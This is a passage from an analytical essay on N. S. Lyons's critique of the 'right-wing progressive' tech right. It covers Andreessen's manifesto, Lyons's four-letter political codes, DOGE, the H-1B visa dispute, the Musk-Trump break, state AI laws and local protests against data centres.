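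Lyons had also drawn on Lewis in an earlier essay, which The American Conservative quotes. He credited Lewis and J.R.R. Tolkien with foreseeing a "perverse techno-state" that would seek total control over humanity. In that essay he aimed the warning at the debunking intelligentsia and the materialist ideologies of progress, but by January 2024 he was applying it to people he counted as allies.

The comparison works for the contempt for ordinary people that Lyons detects in some technologists, but less well for their politics. MacKay argues in *Anti-State Fantasy and the Fiction of the 1940s* that the novel came out of a wider anxiety in wartime Britain that a socialist government might keep emergency powers after the war. Lewis feared a centralising state run by experts. Andreessen, in his own way, fears the same thing, and he would probably see the N.I.C.E. as a government agency that should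 be abolished.

Lyons agrees with Andreessen that statism and central planning are menaces, but says Andreessen is badly wrong to blame them on people who dislike progress. The largest and most horrific cases, he writes, all came from movements that "idolized progress and the glorious unrealized future". An imagined future can excuse anything. He adds that combining techno-utopianism with the ideas of Ayn Rand, the novelist of heroic capitalism, won't remove the danger.

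This is a good correction to the manifesto, in which Andreessen traces many anti-technology ideas to communism. Soviet planners were enthusiastic about dams and tractors, and Mao called his most lethal programme the Great Leap Forward. But Lyons needs to show that people who believe in progress tend to become planners, and he has shown only that the worst planners believed in it. Plenty of Victorian free traders believed in progress as fervently as anyone and wanted the state to do less. Andreessen does share the planners' willingness to treat future benefits as creating obligations for people now, most obviously when he compares delaying AI to murder. That could justify a good deal of coercion, although the manifesto doesn't call for any.

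### Four letters

On 28 February 2024, Lyons published a sequel, "A Better Model of Political Categories". It keeps the two divisions from the January essay and adds two more. He took the form from the Myers-Briggs personality test, which he says is "probably mostly BS", and gave each political outlook a four-letter code. In The Upheaval he defines the letters as ends of a spectrum:

- **Progressive (P) or conservative (C).** This is the January division over change. Progressives think that history moves towards perfection.
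- **Egalitarian (E) or hierarchical (H).** This is the January division between left and right.
- **Individualist (I) or communalist (M).** A strict individualist has only the duties he has agreed to. A communalist is born with duties to family, tribe or nation.
- **Materialist-rationalist (R) or spiritual-intuitive (S).** Materialist-rationalists decide by measurable data and tend to think they can shape the world as they please. Their opposites think a natural or divine order exists and that people must conform to it.

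Lyons classifies communism as PEMR, classical liberalism as PEIR, National Socialism as PHMR and Italian Fascism as PHIR. His "classical reactionary" is CHMS, the exact opposite of classical liberalism, and Anglo-American conservatism is CHIS. He leaves out authoritarianism because he thinks people in power nearly always want to impose themselves.

Lyons gives no code for right-wing progressives, but one is fairly easy to work out from his definitions. They are progressive by name and hierarchical because they are on the right. Andreessen says he believes in "individualism" and calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy", and Lyons says Rationalism is the core belief of most right-wing progressives. This gives PHIR, the code he assigns to Italian Fascism, though he doesn't draw that inference himself.

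The match with Italian Fascism shows little, because the scheme has no letter for nationalism, war, one-party rule or political violence, which are most of what people mean by fascism. The code for Italy is also doubtful. Mussolini's 1932 statement of Fascist doctrine is openly hostile to individualism, and changing that letter would turn PHIR into PHMR and remove the match. Right-wing progressives may not be individualists either, if they would accept an authoritarian who delivered more progress. PHIR is also one letter away from classical liberalism and two from both Anglo-American conservatism and communism. Four yes-or-no questions allow only sixteen codes for all politics, so some very different ideologies are bound to have similar codes.

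The scheme is more useful for seeing what Lyons thinks matters. He says that managerial ideologies, "whether egalitarian or hierarchical", rest on the progressive and materialist-rationalist letters, and that their natural opponents are conservative and spiritual-intuitive. Right-wing progressives have both managerial letters. This is the closest he comes in early 2024 to grouping them with the managers, although the same test would also include classical liberals.

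### Is techno-optimism managerial?

The seven tenets that Lyons attributed to managers in 2023 allow a closer comparison. He doesn't go through the manifesto this way himself.

| Managerial tenet | Andreessen's position | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Technocratic scientism | Technology can solve any material problem, but central planners can't run an economy | Half |
| Utopianism | He denies being a utopian, then endorses "slouching toward Utopia" | Mostly |
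| Meliorism | Every material problem has a technological solution, though humanity is "fallen" | Mostly |
| Liberationism | Technology is "liberatory", and deference to tradition is an enemy when it is blind | Yes |
| Hedonistic materialism | Abundance is the great aim, but people also need to be useful and proud | Partly |
| Homogenizing universalism | Technology is "universalist", but he wants variance and local knowledge | Partly |
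| Abstraction and dematerialization | He looks forward to doing "everything with nothing", but loves trains and skyscrapers | Partly |

Most of the matches concern the future Andreessen wants, while most of the mismatches concern who should decide how to get there. Lyons said in his Ottawa speech, which The Upheaval published, that the heart of managerialism is "the compulsion to control". Andreessen proposes a market in answer to nearly every question about control. He calls central planning a "doom loop", the term Lyons uses for the multiplication of managers. In the Ottawa speech, Lyons also praised democracy as a "spontaneous order" that depends on a laissez-faire trust in people. The two men are close on this point, except that Lyons is talking about voters and Andreessen about buyers and sellers.

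Lyons could reply that a right-wing progressive likes markets only for their results. AI might test this, because Andreessen's case against planning is that planners don't know enough, and a sufficiently capable machine might know much more. Jezos and bayeslord object that planners rely on models simple enough for people to understand, but that objection applies only to human planners. Their better reason to distrust a machine planner is that a hierarchy with one controller at the top has no protection if the controller goes wrong. Andreessen offers less protection against private control. He counts monopolies among his enemies but says markets prevent them.

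Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* makes the accusation more bluntly than Lyons does, saying that the movement subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative. Lyons says the tech right's assumptions are "deeply wrong, and ultimately dangerous", and that a lust for change in the name of progress helped to cause the present mess. In the same essay he says that he knows many right-wing progressives and likes most of them, shares their opposition to "smothering, totalitarian bureaucracy", and finds their vision much more attractive than the woke left's. He also tells conservatives that this is no time to break with allies. He thinks the tech right's philosophy leads towards technocracy, but he doesn't say that its members already form a second managerial class. Calling them a "rival technocracy" is a reasonable inference from the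 N.I.C.E. passage and the four letters, but it is stronger than anything he wrote in early 2024.

### The "ultimate manager"

Lyons returned to AI in the Ottawa speech. Some of "our elites", he said, now speak openly of replacing humanity. AI would first replace human self-government as "the ultimate manager", a calculator apparently free of bias and emotion, and would then replace Man altogether. Managers want a machine in charge, in this account, because human beings are unpredictable and managers fear anything they can't control. The January 2024 essay also had people obey the machine before it replaced them, but they did so because they admired intelligence.

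He doesn't mention the tech right in the speech. He was probably thinking at least partly of people in the AI industry, since they are more likely than most managers to talk about a successor species made of silicon. He nevertheless presents the whole project as the work of managerialism.

That is hard to reconcile with his explanation of why managers believe what they do. In his theory, managers favour complexity because it creates jobs for more managers. An algorithm that managed everything would eliminate those jobs. Renn, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Dismantle the Managerial Class?*, calls AI the first real challenge to managerial society, though he warns that it may be worse than what it replaces. If Renn is right, the managers Lyons blames would be among those who lose under rule by AI, and the people who own the machines would have much more to gain. The belief that experts can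 run society like a machine might then persist without the managers, and Lyons would need a new explanation of whose interests it serves.

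## December 2024 to late 2026: the alliance with Musk and its strains

At the end of his January 2024 essay on the right-wing progressives in The Upheaval, Lyons told conservatives to keep them as allies while the managerial regime was strong. He thought the two camps would probably be starkly at odds over what to do next "if the immediate war is largely won". He expected the technologists to start with more momentum and popularity, at least in the United States, because techno-optimism had beaten nearly every rival in American history. Ten months after the essay, Donald Trump won a second term with the support of both camps.

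### "This is Class War"

On 12 December 2024 Lyons published *The Counter-Revolution Begins* in The Upheaval, with advice for the incoming administration. It argues that managerialism has advanced in waves every 20 to 25 years, from the Progressive era to the "woke" one, and that after each wave conservatives thought they had won while the managers kept most of their gains. Lyons blames conservatism, because people whose instinct is to preserve institutions are badly placed to attack the ones their opponents run. He therefore tells the new administration not to be conservative about institutions at all, and recommends bringing Silicon Valley's "founder's mindset" into movement building. Eleven months earlier he had criticised Andreessen for lacking prudence and respect for inheritance, but he now wanted some of the same temperament, at least for dismantling institutions.

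In the essay's fourth principle, "This is Class War", Lyons explains the coalition as a working-class revolt against the managerial elite, joined by a "new counter-elite" of wealthy right-wing progressives such as Musk. The voters felt managers had attacked their way of life, while the technologists thought bureaucracy and woke ideas were sabotaging American innovation. Both wanted the professional managerial class to stop interfering with them. Lyons says a smaller government wouldn't be enough, because that class would keep its power everywhere else. He wants the class itself to shrink, so he supports the activist Christopher Rufo's hope of cutting enrolment at four-year colleges by more than half.

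Lyons thought a programme to satisfy both groups was "surprisingly straightforward". It included industrial and energy policy, trade in the national interest, support for health and families, deregulation, and an end to diversity programmes. Two other items would be "more painful for the tech elite": much less immigration, including legal immigration, and antitrust action against companies such as Amazon. He expected more trouble from Trump's fondness for East Coast financiers. That was optimistic, since the two painful items affect whom a technology company can hire and how large it can grow.

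The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, was at that point a planned advisory commission under Musk and the biotech entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy. Lyons thought its name could mislead even the people inside it. He wrote that its real purpose was "smashing the powerbase of the managerial regime", not saving taxpayers' money. He doubted that it could do much by looking for inefficiencies, and preferred that Trump refuse to spend money that Congress had approved, which the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 forbids. Lyons considers the act unconstitutional and advised Trump to behave as if it didn't apply to him and let the courts rule on it later.

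This advice is awkward coming from Lyons, whose main complaint about managers is that nobody can hold them to account. Lyons would say that an elected president has a better claim to decide than an unelected agency, but elected legislators had voted for the money.

In the essay, Lyons also calls neoconservatives, the advocates of an assertive American role abroad, "right-managerialists", because in his view they need the managerial state to project American power. He could have applied this category to the tech right but didn't. So he thought people on the right could belong to the regime, but he placed Musk among its opponents.

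### The visa quarrel

The coalition's first big quarrel came two weeks later. On 26 December Ramaswamy wrote on X that American culture had "venerated mediocrity over excellence for way too long", and called for more maths tutoring and fewer sleepovers. First Things' *Is Vivek Right About America?* explains that he was also making a point about H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. Musk joined in and compared the country to a professional sports team that wants to keep winning. Bremmer (2024) called it the biggest fight among Trump's supporters since the election. Daniel Luban says in *Dissent* that Musk and his allies won and kept the programme, although Ramaswamy lost his place at DOGE partly because of his remarks.

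The quarrel fits Lyons's division better than any later event. It was about immigration, which he had just listed as a sore point, and the technologists came out ahead on policy. Only the timing was wrong, because the two camps started fighting long before the counter-revolution had won. Trump had not yet taken office, and Lyons had written two weeks earlier that the counter-revolution had not recaptured "a single yard of bureaucratic territory".

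Lyons discusses the quarrel in "Love of a Nation", an essay of 13 March 2025 that UnHerd also published. He objects that both men talk about America as if it were a corporation. A company may replace its staff to raise profits, but he thinks a nation is more like a family, and parents can't exchange a child for one who gets better marks in maths. He calls the two men's idea of a country "almost indistinguishable" from the "post-national state" of Justin Trudeau, Canada's outgoing left-wing prime minister. He traces both ideas to a post-war elite that treated people as interchangeable units in a machine.

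The belief that human beings are interchangeable was one of the seven tenets of managerial ideology in Lyons's 2023 theory, so he is attributing a managerial belief to Musk here. That is a more serious charge than calling him a progressive, though Lyons softens it by saying that the two "libertarian-leaning businessmen" may hold the belief innocently. The charge isn't quite fair to the sports analogy, because a team that searches the world for the best players can treat nationality as irrelevant without thinking players are interchangeable. Lyons's real objection is that such a team owes nothing to the players it already has.

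*American Strong Gods*, published in The Upheaval on 13 February 2025, says much less about technologists. It argues that Trump has ended the "Long Twentieth Century", in which Western elites suppressed strong loyalties to faith, family and nation for fear of another Hitler. Musk appears as one of the people dismantling the "deep state". Lyons mentions Trump's alliance with the right-wing progressives of Silicon Valley only to say that Trump's new world is "post-liberal" in spite of it. The essay closes with a line from R.R. Reno, the editor of *First Things*: "We don't need more diversity and innovation. We need a home." Lyons doesn't mention that innovation is what the Silicon Valley allies want most.

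### What DOGE achieved

DOGE became more powerful than Lyons had expected. In early February 2025, Luban writes, news broke that Musk's team had gained access to the Treasury's payments system. Secretary of State Marco Rubio later announced that the administration had cancelled 83 percent of programmes at USAID, the foreign-aid agency, according to The New York Sun's *Rubio Says 83 Percent of USAID Programs Will Be Terminated*. By June, the federal government had lost 59,000 jobs, about 2 percent of the total.

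Musk promised to cut $2 trillion, about a third of federal spending, and then reduced the promise to $1 trillion. Econlib's *Poor Elon Musk* puts the actual savings at less than 20 percent of the lower figure.

Lyons had said in advance that saving money wasn't the point of DOGE. Other conservatives took a similar view. Claremont Review of Books' *The Eruption of Mount Elon* says that Trump's appointees were less concerned with big government than with an administrative state that had escaped its constitutional limits. Lyons repeated his view in his *New York Times* essay of 6 June, conceding that DOGE's effect on spending might remain limited but saying that it had "rattled Washington's political establishment". George Magazine's *Why Trump and the New Right Declared War on Bureaucrats* reproduces the essay's opening.

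Rattling is a low standard, and it is convenient for a body that missed its budget target. A better test on Lyons's terms would be whether the managerial class lost power. The near-closure of USAID counts in his favour because it cut off money to many of the non-profits he wanted to defund. A 2 percent fall in federal employment is, by itself, weak evidence of lost power.

Richard Hanania is harsher in *Why the Tech Right Failed* (2026). He says Musk's team consulted none of the Washington scholars who had studied how to shrink the government, and that its haphazard cuts reduced "state capacity", a government's ability to get things done, without meaningfully reducing spending. In January 2024 Lyons had identified "state capacity" as a favourite phrase of right-wing progressives. If Hanania is right, Musk, the most famous of them, damaged something they are supposed to value. DOGE was closer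 to Lyons's plan for a counter-revolution than to his description of what the tech right wants.

### Musk leaves and Lyons joins

Musk left DOGE and broke with Trump at the start of June 2025. The immediate cause was the president's budget, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to The Brooklyn Rail (2025), Musk called it "a disgusting abomination" that would swell the national debt, and said that Trump would have lost the election without him.

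Compact's *Elon's Great Mistake* describes the break between Musk and Trump as the most visible rupture yet in an "anti-clerical coalition". The term comes from Gregory Conti, a columnist at the magazine, who compared the alliance to nobles and commoners uniting against a clergy of professors, lawyers and HR departments. Lyons describes the coalition in a similar way, but neither account explains the break very well. Musk objected to deficits, as do many conservatives who have no interest in settling Mars, and he and Trump were soon trading personal insults.

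Lyons mentioned the break in a single clause in the *New York Times*. He wrote that the campaign against bureaucracy would "soldier on" without Musk, because it came from an old tradition of thought and not from Musk's mind or Trump's alone. Reboot's *Macrodoses 8*, which is hostile to both men, made the same prediction, arguing that conservatives had always wanted to hollow out the administrative state. The historian Quinn Slobodian, quoted by China Heritage, says the conservative think-tankers around Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, already believed that the state had enthroned a parasitic managerial class. If that is right, the technologists brought speed and money to a project that didn't depend on their philosophy.

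The *Times* essay also leaves the tech right's place in the struggle unclear. According to Beyond Labels' summary, anti-managerialism would reduce the power of bureaucracies, including big businesses. Several leaders of the tech right own or finance very big businesses.

On 14 June Lyons announced that he was going into government. UnHerd reported that he would take a senior policy role at the State Department, to help reformulate America's international strategy. He wrote that the next few years were the last chance to save the country from "a totalitarian future", but that he still considered himself a writer and "certainly not" a bureaucratic insider. The State Department planned to lay off as many as 1,600 staff.

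Lyons also announced a book, under contract with Basic Books, that he said would greatly expand and update his account of managerialism. Swift Press, his British publisher, still describes him by his newsletter on its author page, *N. S. Lyons*, and gives no title. *The Upheaval* had published nothing new by November 2026. The disputes that followed can test his forecast, but they don't show which side he would have taken.

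### State AI laws

The budget bill that Musk attacked also contained a ban on state laws regulating AI. On the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis denounced the ban as an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Bannon and Davis reportedly did much to bring about the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove it. In *Tech Progress in Weimar America*, Barthold describes the dispute over the ban as a clash of visions between a tech right that champions growth and discovery and a populist right that stresses heritage and culture. He distinguishes it from the "personality spat" between Trump and Musk.

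Barthold's division is almost the same as Lyons's, and the fight supports it. But a vote of 99 to 1 can't be mainly a split within the right, because every Democrat and nearly every Republican voted the same way. Davis's words also have little to do with heritage, and a left-wing opponent of monopolies could have used them. They fit the antitrust item on Lyons's 2024 list better than they fit his contrast between progress and tradition. Musk had supported California's SB 1047 the year before, so a right-wing progressive won't necessarily oppose state AI laws.

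The technologists did better with the president. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027.

Bannon is the best-known populist opponent of the tech right, and it is hard to tell how much of his opposition is principle and how much is grudge. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, Walter Russell Mead says Bannon thinks the whole purpose of Trump's movement is to crush a ruling elite that includes Silicon Valley's billionaires. Lyons had counted some of those billionaires as a counter-elite on the movement's side. But Bannon also complains that YouTube banned his show, and in December 2025 Musk posted that it was "only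 a matter of time" before Bannon went back to prison. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* suggests that the rift between populists and "techno-oligarchs" may determine the Republican Party's future.

### Data centres and electricity bills

AI has also caused trouble for the coalition in places where few people follow these feuds. Trump promised to cut electricity bills, at one point by half. Pearls and Irritations' *The Tech Right and MAGA are heading for a collision* reports that household rates climbed sharply in many areas that support him, and attributes nearly half of the recent increases to data centres. It estimates that by 2028 a typical household near them will pay $70 more a month. Rural communities in Virginia, Ohio, Georgia and Arizona have organised against the substations and power lines that the data centres need.

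These protests are weak evidence for a conflict between conservatives and progressives over the purpose of politics. People often oppose a large industrial site that raises their bills, whatever they think of progress.

But the protests create a problem for Lyons's list of common interests. He had said energy policy would please both workers and billionaires, but in these places they were now competing for the same electricity.

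The protests also count against part of Lyons's forecast, that the technologists would lead in both momentum and popularity. The industry was less popular in the rural communities that were fighting its substations, though it did have momentum in Washington. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* puts Big Tech "in the driver's seat" there and says social conservatives "have been taken for a ride". It describes Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Musk standing in a line behind Trump at his inauguration. Of the four, only Musk clearly fit what Lyons meant by a right-wing progressive. The others ran companies that Republicans had spent years attacking, and had good commercial reasons to be there.

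### Critics who see one project

Some critics dispute the line Lyons draws between reactionaries and futurists. Jacobin's *Donald Trump’s Reactionary Futurism* (2025) argues that the far right has long combined nostalgia for ancient glory with a fetish for modern machines, and that Trump's administration is using new technologies of surveillance and information control to make the future resemble an idealised past. On this view, Lyons's reactionaries and futurists are often the same people. Geremie Barmé goes further in China Heritage, placing Lyons himself in the "Dark Enlightenment", the neo-reactionary movement of Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land, which he says favours rule by an elite. This description is too hasty, because Lyons praises mass democracy at length and had criticised the neo-reactionaries for caring more about progress than virtue, though it is fairer as a comment on his advice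 that a president should ignore a spending law.

Luban makes the more careful argument. He accepts that there are real tensions, above all between Trump's pro-business policies and his working-class voters. But he says most of the leading figures in the two camps share personal connections and a good deal of ideology, and are unlikely to fall out over their basic goal of trying "to break the twentieth-century state". Lyons had welcomed the end of the Long Twentieth Century in the same season, so the two writers largely agree about what the coalition was doing, but disagree about whether its members wanted anything else in common. The evidence so far suggests that Luban is right about dismantling the state, which continued after Musk left, and that Lyons is right about immigration, where the camps wanted opposite things from the start.

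Others doubt that the technologists stayed a separate camp. McGillis reports Jasmine Sun's impression that, after a year of Trump's second term, technologists of Andreessen's type, who had come for deregulation, were embarrassed and retreating. He thinks a more populist strain around Peter Thiel will last because many younger Americans share its grievance. Thiel wrote in a 2020 email of a "broken generational compact", and McGillis says that younger people in tech, as elsewhere, feel that the baby boomers have shut them out. This would give some technologists a reason to side with populists that is unrelated to maximising progress.

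Hanania thinks the populists changed the technologists more than the reverse. He had predicted that self-made entrepreneurs with scientific backgrounds would make the Republican coalition more factual and technocratic. Instead, he says, many of those he knew came to doubt the 2020 election result and the scientific consensus on mRNA vaccines. Andreessen's firm was spending unprecedented sums on the 2026 midterm elections, which Hanania thinks helped sustain Trump's movement when it was weak. Much of his evidence comes from private group chats and friendships, which others cannot check. But he helped popularise the term "Tech Right" and had reason to want his prediction to come true, which makes his account of its failure more credible.
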